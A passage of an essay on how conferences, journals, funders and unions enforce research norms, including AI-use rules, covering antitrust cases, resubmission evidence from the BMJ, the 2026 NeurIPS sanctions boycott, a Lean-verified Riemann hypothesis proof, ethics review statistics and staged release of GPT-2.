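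Good intentions are not a defence either. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because courts applying the rule of reason look at whether a restraint helps or harms competition, and the society was claiming that competition itself was harmful. An association of translators would face the same objection if it forbade members to offer lower prices for AI-assisted work on the grounds that cheap translations are unsafe. It would have a stronger case if it required a human to check every medical translation and left members free to set their own prices, since the Court accepted that ethical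 rules can sometimes promote competition.

A body can also be liable for what its volunteers do. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes safety codes that most American states have adopted. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that shuts off a boiler when the water runs low, and Hydrolevel was selling a new rival. A McDonnell & Miller executive on the relevant ASME committee and the committee's chairman helped draft a letter asking whether a device like Hydrolevel's met the code. The chairman then wrote the reply, which implied that it did not, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the Supreme Court held the society liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

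AI conferences and journals rely on volunteers, some of whom work for companies that sell AI models, detectors or editing services. A committee that decides which tools authors may use should exclude anyone whose employer sells such tools, and someone outside the committee should check its rulings before it publishes them.

A state professional board can be liable under antitrust law despite its official status. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but six of its eight members were practising dentists. Other dentists, who stood to make money from the board's rule, had elected those six, and the salons and kiosks that whitened teeth had no vote, nor did their customers. Dentists complained to the board about these businesses, mostly because they charged less, and it sent at least 47 letters ordering providers to stop. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*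 (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A board of practising lawyers or doctors that ordered an AI service out of its market would face the same test.

European law also requires a body that both competes in a market and controls who may enter it to have clear, transparent and non-discriminatory criteria and proportionate penalties. The International Skating Union organises championships and also decides whether others may hold them. It threatened skaters with bans, up to a lifetime, for taking part in events it had not authorised, and two Dutch speed skaters complained. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the finding that the union's rules restricted competition by their nature. The court also objected that skaters could challenge the union's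 decisions only before arbitrators in Switzerland, beyond the effective control of EU courts.

A conference would come close to the skating case if it barred researchers who had published at a rival with a more permissive AI rule. Punishing people only for what they do at the conference itself is much safer. In an earlier case, *Meca-Medina* (2006), the same court accepted that anti-doping rules can be lawful if they serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. A ban on AI in reviews is more like a doping rule than the skating union's ban on outside events.

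### What a private body may still do

A single conference or journal that rejects papers for breaking its own published rule probably faces little antitrust risk, because it is choosing what to publish and authors can submit elsewhere. The risk grows when venues act together. If ten leading conferences agreed to enforce one another's bans, an excluded researcher could call it a boycott. ICML's practice of giving out names on request is safer, as long as each venue makes its own decision.

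Joint rules can also be lawful. The medical journals that refused unregistered trials acted together, but any researcher could comply by filling in a form, and the editors were not shutting out competing journals. A shared duty to disclose AI use would also be easy to comply with and would not shut out competitors. A shared ban on using AI to polish prose would be harder to defend if the publishers that adopted it also sold human editing.

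How a body reaches its decision also matters. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had broken none of the association's rules, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that they could still be liable. It explained that courts tolerate private standards because they can be based on expert judgement and set through procedures that stop interested parties from biasing the result. Giving everybody a vote can make a standard easier to capture, even if it looks like the most democratic way to get consent. An association that wants to restrict AI is better protected if it publishes its evidence, invites objections from the companies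 affected and gives reasons for its decision.

State law sometimes requires a fair hearing as well. In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974), California's supreme court held that when membership in a professional society matters to a dentist's career, the society must give a rejected applicant its reasons and a chance to respond. Nobody can be sure that a court would apply this to a conference, but an author banned for a year from the main venues in their field could argue that it should.

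Unions have much more freedom. American workers who jointly refuse to work are restraining trade in the ordinary sense, but Congress exempted them from antitrust law in 1914 and strengthened the exemption in 1932. The courts also protected agreements between unions and employers on pay and working conditions. This is why Hollywood's studios could negotiate as a group and accept the same limits on AI.

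A union loses the exemption if it helps businesses shut out their competitors. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), New York's electricians had agreed with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere, and the Supreme Court held that this was illegal. Likewise, writers and studios could not safely agree to keep independent companies' AI-made films out of cinemas.

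Most novelists and illustrators are freelancers, and the exemption generally does not cover them. It did not protect about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who stopped accepting new poor clients in 1983 until the city raised their fees. City officials had some sympathy with them, but in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) the Supreme Court ruled the boycott was illegal price-fixing. Freelance illustrators who jointly refused to work for any publisher that used AI images would risk a similar case, especially if they also demanded higher fees. Each can still refuse individually, and together they can ask legislators to change the law.

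## When people take their work elsewhere

Even a lawful penalty has little force against people who can get what they want somewhere else. An author can send a rejected paper to a less strict journal. A large group of authors can leave a conference together, which may hurt the conference more than it hurts them. A company with a famous result can post it on its own website without going through a journal.

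### Resubmitting to another journal

The best evidence on resubmission comes from medicine. The *BMJ*, like some other journals, requires researchers to register clinical trials in advance. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) traced 176 trials submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021 that did not meet this rule. Researchers had registered 146 of them late, half of these by more than six months. They had not registered 23 at all, and had entered seven in registries that the rule does not recognise.

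Journals eventually published 155 of the 176 (88%), typically about a year after the authors first submitted to the *BMJ*. The *BMJ* published one, after the researchers explained that they had tried to register on time but an incorrect email address had stopped the registry from recording it. The other 154 appeared elsewhere, many in well-regarded journals. Of the 155, 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the same registration rule.

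Only 24 of the 155 papers stated that the trial had not been properly registered. Another ten gave the dates of registration and first enrolment, so a careful reader could have worked it out. The remaining 121 did neither.

Some authors had also misinformed the *BMJ*. Since 2021 its submission form has included an optional question about whether the trial was registered in advance. Researchers answered it for 72 late-registered trials, and wrongly said yes for 60. Some may have misunderstood, because American law allows registration up to 21 days after enrolment begins. But that can't explain many of the wrong answers if the delays were like those in the earlier group, where only about one late trial in ten was registered within 19 days.

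Resubmission reduces L, the loss from being caught, in the deterrence condition. Suppose a team values a paper in the *BMJ* at 400 hours of work and one in a good specialist journal at 300. If every journal enforced the rule, a team that would otherwise have got into the *BMJ* would lose all 400 hours. If the team instead has an 88% chance of publishing in the specialist journal, it recovers 264 hours on average and loses 136.

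A loss of 136 hours is still enough to deter a team that would register late only because it is busy. If registering on time takes five hours, the chance of being caught needs to be only about 4%. But some researchers want to be free to choose their main outcome after they have seen the data. If that freedom is worth 150 hours to them, a 38% chance of being caught would have deterred them when every journal enforced the rule. Now even certain detection would not deter them, because the freedom is worth more than the 136 hours they would lose. The *BMJ* also rejects most of the research it receives for other reasons, so the average loss from breaking its rule is even smaller.

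Blanco and colleagues did not track the properly registered trials that the *BMJ* had rejected. Those might also have taken a year to appear, and in similar journals, so the study can't show how much the fault itself hurt the authors. It does show that editors rarely carried out their threat to keep trials with this fault out of every journal that follows the rule.

*Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* (Pscheidl, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compared COVID-19 trials in journals that follow the rule requiring registration before enrolment with trials in journals that don't. Researchers had registered 69% of the 118 trials in the first group on time, against 26% of the 31 in the second. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, even with so few trials in the second group. But big international trials are much more likely to be registered on time,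 and probably also more likely to appear in journals that follow the rule. Resubmission would widen the gap too. If strict journals rejected every trial registered late and lax ones published them all, every trial in the strict journals would have been registered on time, even if the rule had never persuaded anyone to do so.

Authors who break AI rules may find resubmission even easier. A late registration stays on the public record, but an author can remove a fake reference in an afternoon, and the next journal will never see it. ICML rejected papers in March 2026 for an offence in a co-author's review of somebody else's work. The papers themselves needed no correction before going to another conference. NeurIPS was due to take submissions in May, so the penalty for those authors may have been little more than two months' delay.

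### The boycott of NeurIPS

One author leaving makes no difference to a conference, but in March 2026 NeurIPS risked losing a large part of its contributors at once over a rule unrelated to how they used AI.

NeurIPS belongs to a foundation in California and has to obey American sanctions. Baptista reported for Reuters that it had previously refused papers only from people and organisations on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which is often used against militants and drug traffickers. On 23 March, NeurIPS published a handbook that linked to a much broader government database. The companies affected included Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

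On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main computer science society, called on all Chinese researchers in the field to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. According to Guangming Daily (2026), the federation also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the organisers did not correct the rule promptly. Chinese universities use that list when they decide on promotions, so the threat affected people who might have ignored an appeal to principle.

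Two days later, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national body that funds researchers, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer pay for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and would spend the money on other conferences. Researchers could no longer cite papers accepted there as representative achievements when they applied for CAST projects. However, CAST would still recognise a paper's influence if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated it.

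Later that day NeurIPS reversed the rule. NeurIPS (2026) explained that it had linked to the wrong sanctions tool because of a miscommunication with its lawyers, apologised, and denied intending to go beyond its legal obligations. The corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, still bars anyone on the narrower list and anyone the organisers reasonably believe is affiliated with those on it. It treats peer review as a service that the law forbids NeurIPS to provide to them. That may be overcautious, since Caixin Global notes that the Treasury said in 2004 that ordinary peer review was permissible.

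The explanation is plausible, because the corrected rule matches what NeurIPS had done before. But the broader rule stayed in place for four days, and the organisers withdrew it within hours of CAST's announcement. The boycott probably sped up the correction, even if they would have made it eventually. In 2019, IEEE, an engineers' association, similarly lifted a restriction on Huawei employees soon after the CCF protested.

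### Why a large group has more power than its members

NeurIPS needs its contributors to review papers as well as submit them. In 2025 it received 21,575 submissions, accepted 5,290 and relied on 21,921 technical reviewers, according to NeurIPS (2025). The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that China overtook the United States that year in the number of papers presented, and that Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor.

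Suppose each NeurIPS paper needs four reviews, so that each reviewer writes about 3.9. If 30% of reviewers refused to review but everyone kept submitting, the rest would each have to write 5.6. If the same 30% also withheld 30% of the papers, the workload would return to 3.9. A boycott of both reviewing and submitting might therefore leave the conference running fairly smoothly. The damage would come later, when researchers elsewhere noticed that they could no longer follow the field by attending, and the conference became less valuable to everyone.

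A boycott is hard to organise without someone who can reward or punish those taking part. Each researcher would prefer to keep publishing at NeurIPS while others make the sacrifice. CAST and the CCF could change that, because they influence grants and promotions. But the refusals also spread to people over whom they have no such influence. Caixin Global reports that Jiang Nan, an associate professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who had reviewed for NeurIPS since 2020, declined in 2026.

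CAST kept its policy on NeurIPS papers after the apology. A former area chair told The Wire China that many Chinese colleagues had decided not to submit, fearing that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. National scientific bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

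NeurIPS grew despite the boycott. China Science Daily (2026) reports that researchers were due to present nearly 8,000 papers there in December, compared with 5,290 accepted the year before, though the two figures may not count the same tracks. The growth doesn't show how many Chinese researchers stayed away, because a rise in papers from elsewhere could have hidden the loss, but it suggests that the remaining boycott did not seriously threaten the conference in 2026.

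The long-term effect may be greater. If Chinese conferences become good enough to build a career on, researchers who publish there will have a better alternative whenever NeurIPS makes a rule they dislike, including one on AI. Chinese and American researchers were already working together less. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that collaboration between the two countries in AI had peaked in 2019.

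Most AI-use norms are unlikely to provoke a boycott like this, because the people who break them are scattered and don't want to identify themselves. A boycott is more likely if a rule burdens a large group that already has an organisation to speak for it. A complete ban on polishing English with AI could provoke one at a conference that depends on Chinese authors. The organisers would be wise to consult national societies before announcing such a ban, since this dispute did lasting harm in four days.

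### Publishing without a journal

A company may not need a journal or conference to announce a major result. OpenAI said on its own website that it had resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. In *AI companies have hijacked academic norms*, Yates (2026) argues that companies use scientific results to attract investors before selling shares to the public.

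Such a company traditionally needed a journal, because few people would believe an important proof until expert referees had checked it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, did not have to wait for referees because it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main mathematical library, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

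The version of the proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified ran to 17 million lines. A referee who read 1,000 lines every working day would need about 68 years to finish it. Even the 76,000-line version that appeared five days later would take about 15 weeks. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reported computer checks that confirmed this version too. A computer checks the steps of a proof far more reliably than a person could. People still have to confirm that the statement it checked is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions, but that is a much smaller job, and volunteers can do it without a journal.

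If a leading mathematics journal now refused the proof because Anthropic had broken one of the journal's rules, the theorem would still be true and other mathematicians could still use it. Anthropic would already have the publicity and the credit for proving it first. The journal might lose more than the company, since it would not get to publish one of the most important proofs in the history of mathematics.

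A journal could still withhold its approval, which can help an individual mathematician's career. It can ask for an explanation that people can understand, which a computer check doesn't provide. It may also control access to prize money, though that would matter much less to a frontier developer than to a mathematician. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has traditionally required publication in a respected refereed outlet followed by a two-year wait.

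Yates points out that journals even give these companies free advertising, because authors who declare that they used ChatGPT or Claude put the name of a commercial product in the scientific record. A journal could ask authors to describe the tool without naming it, but the disclosure would be less useful because readers couldn't tell which model was used.

Mathematics is an extreme case because a computer can settle whether a proof is correct. No program can certify from a text alone that a drug works or that a new model is safe. Readers have to trust whoever collected the data, so a company making such a claim has more reason to want an outside body to vouch for it. That body may not have to be a journal, though, because the company can also invite an evaluator of its choice.

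Companies also still send work to conferences. Google ranked second among the affiliations of NeurIPS authors in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Conferences help companies recruit, and many of their researchers want publications that a future employer will recognise. NeurIPS could therefore put some pressure on a company by refusing its employees' papers. But this would affect the employees first, and the company could compensate them with higher pay.

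### Common rules

If every journal and conference adopted the same rule, people couldn't avoid it by resubmitting their work elsewhere. Medical editors have tried this for two decades, and it changed behaviour a great deal when it began. But journals lose papers by following the rule, so each has an incentive to quietly make an exception and accept a paper that its rivals turned down. The German states had the same incentive to lift their bans on the ribbon loom.

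The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors cannot stop authors from taking their papers to laxer journals because it has no way to check whether journals follow its recommendations. It used to publish a list of journals that claimed to follow them, but dropped it in April 2025 over concerns about its accuracy. An author could therefore find a lax journal even among those that claimed to comply.

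Blanco and colleagues suggest that journals print the exact dates of registration and first enrolment in every abstract, that editors rather than peer reviewers verify them, and that journals explain any exceptions they make. This would take a few minutes per paper and would let readers catch an editor who ignored the rule. It would not stop researchers from changing a trial's start date in the registry so that a late registration looks punctual, which Pscheidl and colleagues found in two of 188 trials.

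Shared AI rules would be harder to check. Two conferences could agree to reject papers with fake references, and each could look for them. It would be more difficult to agree to refuse a paper because its author had used a chatbot in a review for the other conference. The second conference would have to trust the first one's finding and turn away work that might be excellent, and such a joint refusal is also riskier under antitrust law.

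When conferences all follow the same rules, they also all make the same mistakes. If every leading AI conference used one detector and it misread a certain kind of writing, authors who wrote that way would have no leading conference left to submit to. A laxer conference makes rules harder to enforce, but it gives people whom stricter conferences have treated unfairly another place to submit. Different rules also let organisers learn from each other. ICML could not have offered reviewers a choice of two AI policies if it had first needed every other conference to agree.

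### Shared records

Conferences can keep their own rules and still tell each other who has broken them. NeurIPS lists several penalties for collusion between authors and reviewers, including "sharing of identities with sister conferences", rejecting all the colluders' papers, and informing their universities or employers.

If a reviewer saves 8 hours by using AI but risks the rejection of their own paper, worth 200 hours, the deterrent depends on how much of that value they can recover elsewhere. If they can recover 150 hours, the chance of being caught must be at least 16% to deter them. If half of the other venues check the shared record and refuse the paper, the reviewer recovers only 75 hours on average, and a 6.4% chance is enough. If all of them do, a 4% chance is enough.

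The record also raises the harm to an innocent person from 50 hours to 200. At NeurIPS, people accused of collusion can respond, but the programme chairs decide in a hurry because of the review timetable, and their decision is final. A hurried decision does limited damage if the accused person loses only one paper, but much more if other conferences rely on it without looking at the evidence. A fair record would include the evidence and the accused person's reply, and would expire after a few years, but most conferences don't have the staff for this.

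There is little public evidence on whether conferences use such records or whether the records deter anyone. Clinical trial registries are an almost ideal shared record, yet most trials that broke the *BMJ*'s rule were still published in another journal. A shared record has little effect unless someone at the next journal has a reason to check it.

Pscheidl and colleagues propose that researchers who combine many trials into a single review should check registration themselves and leave out any trial that was not registered in advance. A team could then no longer escape the penalty by finding a lax journal, because the reviews that doctors rely on would still exclude its trial. The reviews would also have less evidence to draw on. Only 58% of the 188 COVID-19 trials would have clearly qualified. The rule would have kept 97% of the international trials run at several centres but only 30% of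 single-centre trials, and it would have excluded many trials from outside Europe. Nobody yet knows whether the threat of exclusion would make researchers register earlier.

### Funders and employers

A funder can apply a rule wherever a researcher publishes, so the researcher can't avoid it by changing journals. Hsiao (2026), in *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*, reports that the US National Science Foundation intends to forbid the researchers it funds from collaborating with organisations on American restricted-party lists. A funder could similarly make it a condition of its grants that researchers disclose how they used AI in every paper the grants pay for.

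The *BMJ* study gives some support for this approach. After Blanco and colleagues adjusted for trial size and other features, the odds of breaking the registration rule were about one-fifth as high for trials with non-profit funding as for trials that reported no funding. The study can't show whether funders insisted on registration or chose better-organised teams, but the difference is large enough to make funders worth recruiting.

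Bodies that evaluate researchers have had less consistent success. Before the 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the CCF downgraded the conference from A to B on its list. Authors in China still sent more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of all submissions, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (roughly, "Looking back at IJCAI 2026"). The article concludes that people may have overestimated the list's influence. But it gives no figure for the previous year, so the downgrade may have deterred some authors while others took their place.

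A small fee at the same conference seems to have had a clearer effect. IJCAI charged $100 for each additional paper when an author appeared on more than one, and used the money to pay reviewers. The share of submissions whose authors had no other paper there rose from 25% to 40%. Some authors presumably sent their other papers elsewhere. That was fine if IJCAI mainly wanted fewer papers to review, but a failure if it wanted those papers to improve.

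Funders and employers have their own aims, which is the main drawback of relying on them. CAST used its power to defend Chinese institutions, and the National Science Foundation's rule serves American security policy. A conference that asks such bodies to enforce its AI rules may find it hard to refuse their requests in return. Researchers also tend to do more than a rule requires when their funding is at stake. A computer scientist at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side".

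Employers can also act on weaker evidence than a conference would accept, and losing a job is far worse than having a paper rejected. If a conference reports someone to their university, it should say how sure it is and what the person said in their defence.

Reporting a breach to an employer works only if the employer disapproves of the breach. A university may be embarrassed to learn that a professor let a chatbot write reviews, but a frontier developer that chose to announce a result without a journal will not punish the employee who wrote the announcement. The developer also doesn't need a public grant to do the research.

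## Asking researchers to disclose or withhold dangerous work

A paper can comply with every rule on AI use and still help someone do harm, for instance by describing a cheap way to produce convincing fake news. Conferences have mostly responded by asking authors to discuss such risks. Occasionally a journal or company has tried to withhold the dangerous details instead, but neither approach has kept much from being published.

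### The broader impact statement

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by stating that the section was "not applicable", which the organisers allowed for very theoretical work. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

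Ashurst and colleagues counted how many statements used certain words, not how many discussed a harm. Synonyms for "positive" appeared in 90% of statements, synonyms for "negative" in 80% and synonyms for "limitation" in only 37%. This measure is crude, because an author can describe a way of spying on people without using any of those words. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos closely read a sample of 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Bias came up in 24% of them and privacy in 19%, and some authors left out harms or said there were none.

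Authors had little reason to put more effort into their broader impact statements. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that NeurIPS did not reject papers solely because of the statement. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of respondents had spent less than two hours on it, and just under half had spent less than one.

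The organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist for 2021, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. One question is whether the authors discussed any potential negative effects on society. This discussion can appear anywhere in the paper, but it now counts towards the page limit, which leaves less room for the results.

### What happens when a reviewer raises a concern

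In 2020 NeurIPS also began letting reviewers flag a paper for review by ethics specialists. That year the organisers sent the specialists 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. Prunkl and colleagues report that the organisers rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors rewrote the impact section or removed problematic data. The four rejected papers presumably had other weaknesses too, because NeurIPS did not allow rejection on ethical grounds alone until 2021, according to *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022).

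The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called the rejections alarming. He asked how NeurIPS would guard against ideological bias, and since when conferences had been "in the business of policing the perceived ethics of technical papers". Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, replied that such critics dismissed qualitative work because they had no skill in it, according to New Vision Tech News' *scientific conferences in the business of policing the perceived ethics* (2020). The next year's organisers took a softer position. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive" and said they did not want to police submissions.

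Conferences have published these results:

| Conference | Papers flagged | Accepted on conditions | Rejected at least partly on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2021 | About 150 | 7 at first | 1 of the 7 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 of 9,122 | 8 | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2021, datasets track | 10 | Not reported | 1 |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | 5 | 0 |

The figures for NAACL, a language-processing conference, come from *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*, by its chairs Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021). ICLR reported that it accepted or rejected flagged papers in the usual way, apart from its five conditional acceptances. In the main track of NeurIPS 2021, ethics review changed the decision on nine papers, about one in a thousand submissions. The organisers rejected one of the nine because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due.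 None of these accounts identifies a rejected paper, so outsiders cannot judge whether any of the rejected papers was dangerous.

Later reports give less detail about outcomes. In 2022 the NeurIPS datasets track had 81 flagged papers, of which 31 had confirmed problems. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four papers but left the decision to the track's organisers. The following year, 502 of 13,321 papers were flagged, but NeurIPS (2023) did not report any decisions on them.

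The 2021 figures suggest that chance is a bigger problem than the bias Domingos worried about. As an experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists, so a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. In about a quarter of the cases that two ethics specialists reviewed, one saw an ethical problem and the other did not.

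### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS still uses the checklist. Under its code of ethics, it refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems" and expects authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct for users. In extreme cases, the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that they should generally reward authors for being open about possible harms, which gives authors less reason to hide them. In a call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) explained that it had rejected only a few papers for gross violations and had invited their authors to revise and resubmit.

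ICML requires an impact statement but supplies a two-sentence text that authors may copy word for word. The text says that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICLR's rules for papers due in September 2026 require authors to state how they used AI but only recommend an ethics statement, so authors can choose whether to mention what their work could be used for.

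ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) describes a stronger disclosure rule. Language-processing conferences now publish each accepted paper's checklist, which covers the work's potential impacts, and may reject a paper without review if the answers are misleading. Publication lets readers catch authors who falsely claim to have considered a risk.

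All these rules suit research with an obvious application, such as face recognition, better than research that makes AI more capable in general. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors need not fully address risks from speculative applications of general-purpose methods. This limit is sensible because nobody can list every use of a faster training algorithm. But such an algorithm may matter more to the safety of advanced AI than another face-recognition system, and its authors can use the stock statement.

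### The bird flu papers

Biologists had already faced the question of whether to publish dangerous results at all. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted the other to *Nature*. Fouchier had announced his team's result at a conference in Malta that September, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

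The editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments. Gerald Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over the journals. The journals held the papers back anyway, and were prepared to cut the details if the government found a way to supply them to researchers who needed them.

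The US government never found a middle course between publishing the papers and classifying them. Under a policy dating from 1985, it either lets scientists publish fundamental research freely or classifies it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that export controls were the only other option, and that classifying the papers was impractical because the work had been done in an open laboratory.

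In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that both papers should appear in full, once the organisers had worked out how to explain them to the public. In March the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Before publishing, Fouchier had to get an export licence from the Dutch government, which, unlike the board, had the legal power to stop him.

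The journals' cooperation therefore delayed the results by about half a year. The researchers' own pause was longer. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and they kept extending the pause until it had lasted a year. The field was small, everyone in it knew who could do the work, and its members had reason to fear that governments would impose something worse.

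### How often journals refuse

In 2003, after the anthrax attacks in the United States, 32 editors, mostly American, agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit to society, but they rarely had to. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that in a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals, editors sent three for an extra security review. Between 2005 and 2008, the publisher of *Nature* received 74,000 biology submissions and identified 28 that someone might misuse. It rejected none of them for that reason.

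Journals also published other disputed papers, including one on rebuilding the 1918 flu virus and one on making horsepox from scratch, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*.

These numbers do not prove that the editors were lax, since very few papers may have been dangerous, and some authors may have toned theirs down or never submitted them. But many editors were not looking for dangerous papers. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life-science journals, of which 155 replied. Only 7.7% of those had a written policy on research that could be misused, and one editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term for them. Rappert adds that the guidelines did not explain how to weigh a future benefit against a future harm. An editor who is unsure will find it easier to publish, because complaints will come from rejected authors but not from the potential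 victims of an attack.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It published a paper about the model but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August. In November it released the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

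Supporters thought the delay gave others time to prepare and set a precedent for when a model really was dangerous. Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger for publicity and kept the model from the academics best placed to study it. The delay was also easy to get around. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing time. By 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a model of that size for $672.

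The absence of misuse does not settle who was right, because the model may have been harmless all along, or nine months may have been too short for anyone to exploit it. The episode does show that one developer can delay the spread of a method only until someone else is willing to pay to repeat the work.

It also started a debate about what AI researchers should publish. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities, recommended that researchers consider the risks early, that conferences review them, and that the field reward people who report them. But companies had already begun to decide for themselves what to disclose. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020 but kept the model on its own servers and sold access to it. In 2023 it declined to reveal even the size of GPT-4, citing both safety and competition, and outsiders could not tell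 how much each reason counted.

Other companies let anyone download their models. Meta at first released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, in February 2023, but somebody leaked it within about a week. In 2025 OpenAI released its first downloadable language models since GPT-2. Developers have no common norm on withholding models, so they decide case by case, usually with a commercial interest in the decision.

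### Why review comes too late

Reviewers see a paper only after its authors have collected the data, built the system and run the experiments, so a rejection cannot undo that work. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rejection changes what authors do next. Among ICLR papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that were then rejected or withdrawn, it found 446 that later appeared in public elsewhere.

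In 217 of these, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they discussed it. They had altered the methods or procedures in question in only 76 (17%), for example by removing people's names from the data or adding a safety test. In a closer reading of 25 cases, Nishi and colleagues found that authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

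The 17% probably understates the effect of a well-founded flag. In 2021, when two ethics specialists at NeurIPS reviewed the same flagged paper, both saw no problem about 35% of the time. If the same share of the 446 flags were mistaken, about 288 papers would have had something to fix, and the 76 would be 26% of those. The study also leaves out authors who dropped a project because of a flag. Still, most authors seem to have treated the criticism as something to get past, which would not have been hard if the next conference was as inconsistent as NeurIPS and had only a 13% chance of raising the same concern.

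Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors confidentially tell the next conference about any earlier flag on their paper, and whether they acted on it or disputed it. An independent specialist could then review the paper again. This would resemble the misconduct records that some conferences share, but it would rely on authors to report themselves.

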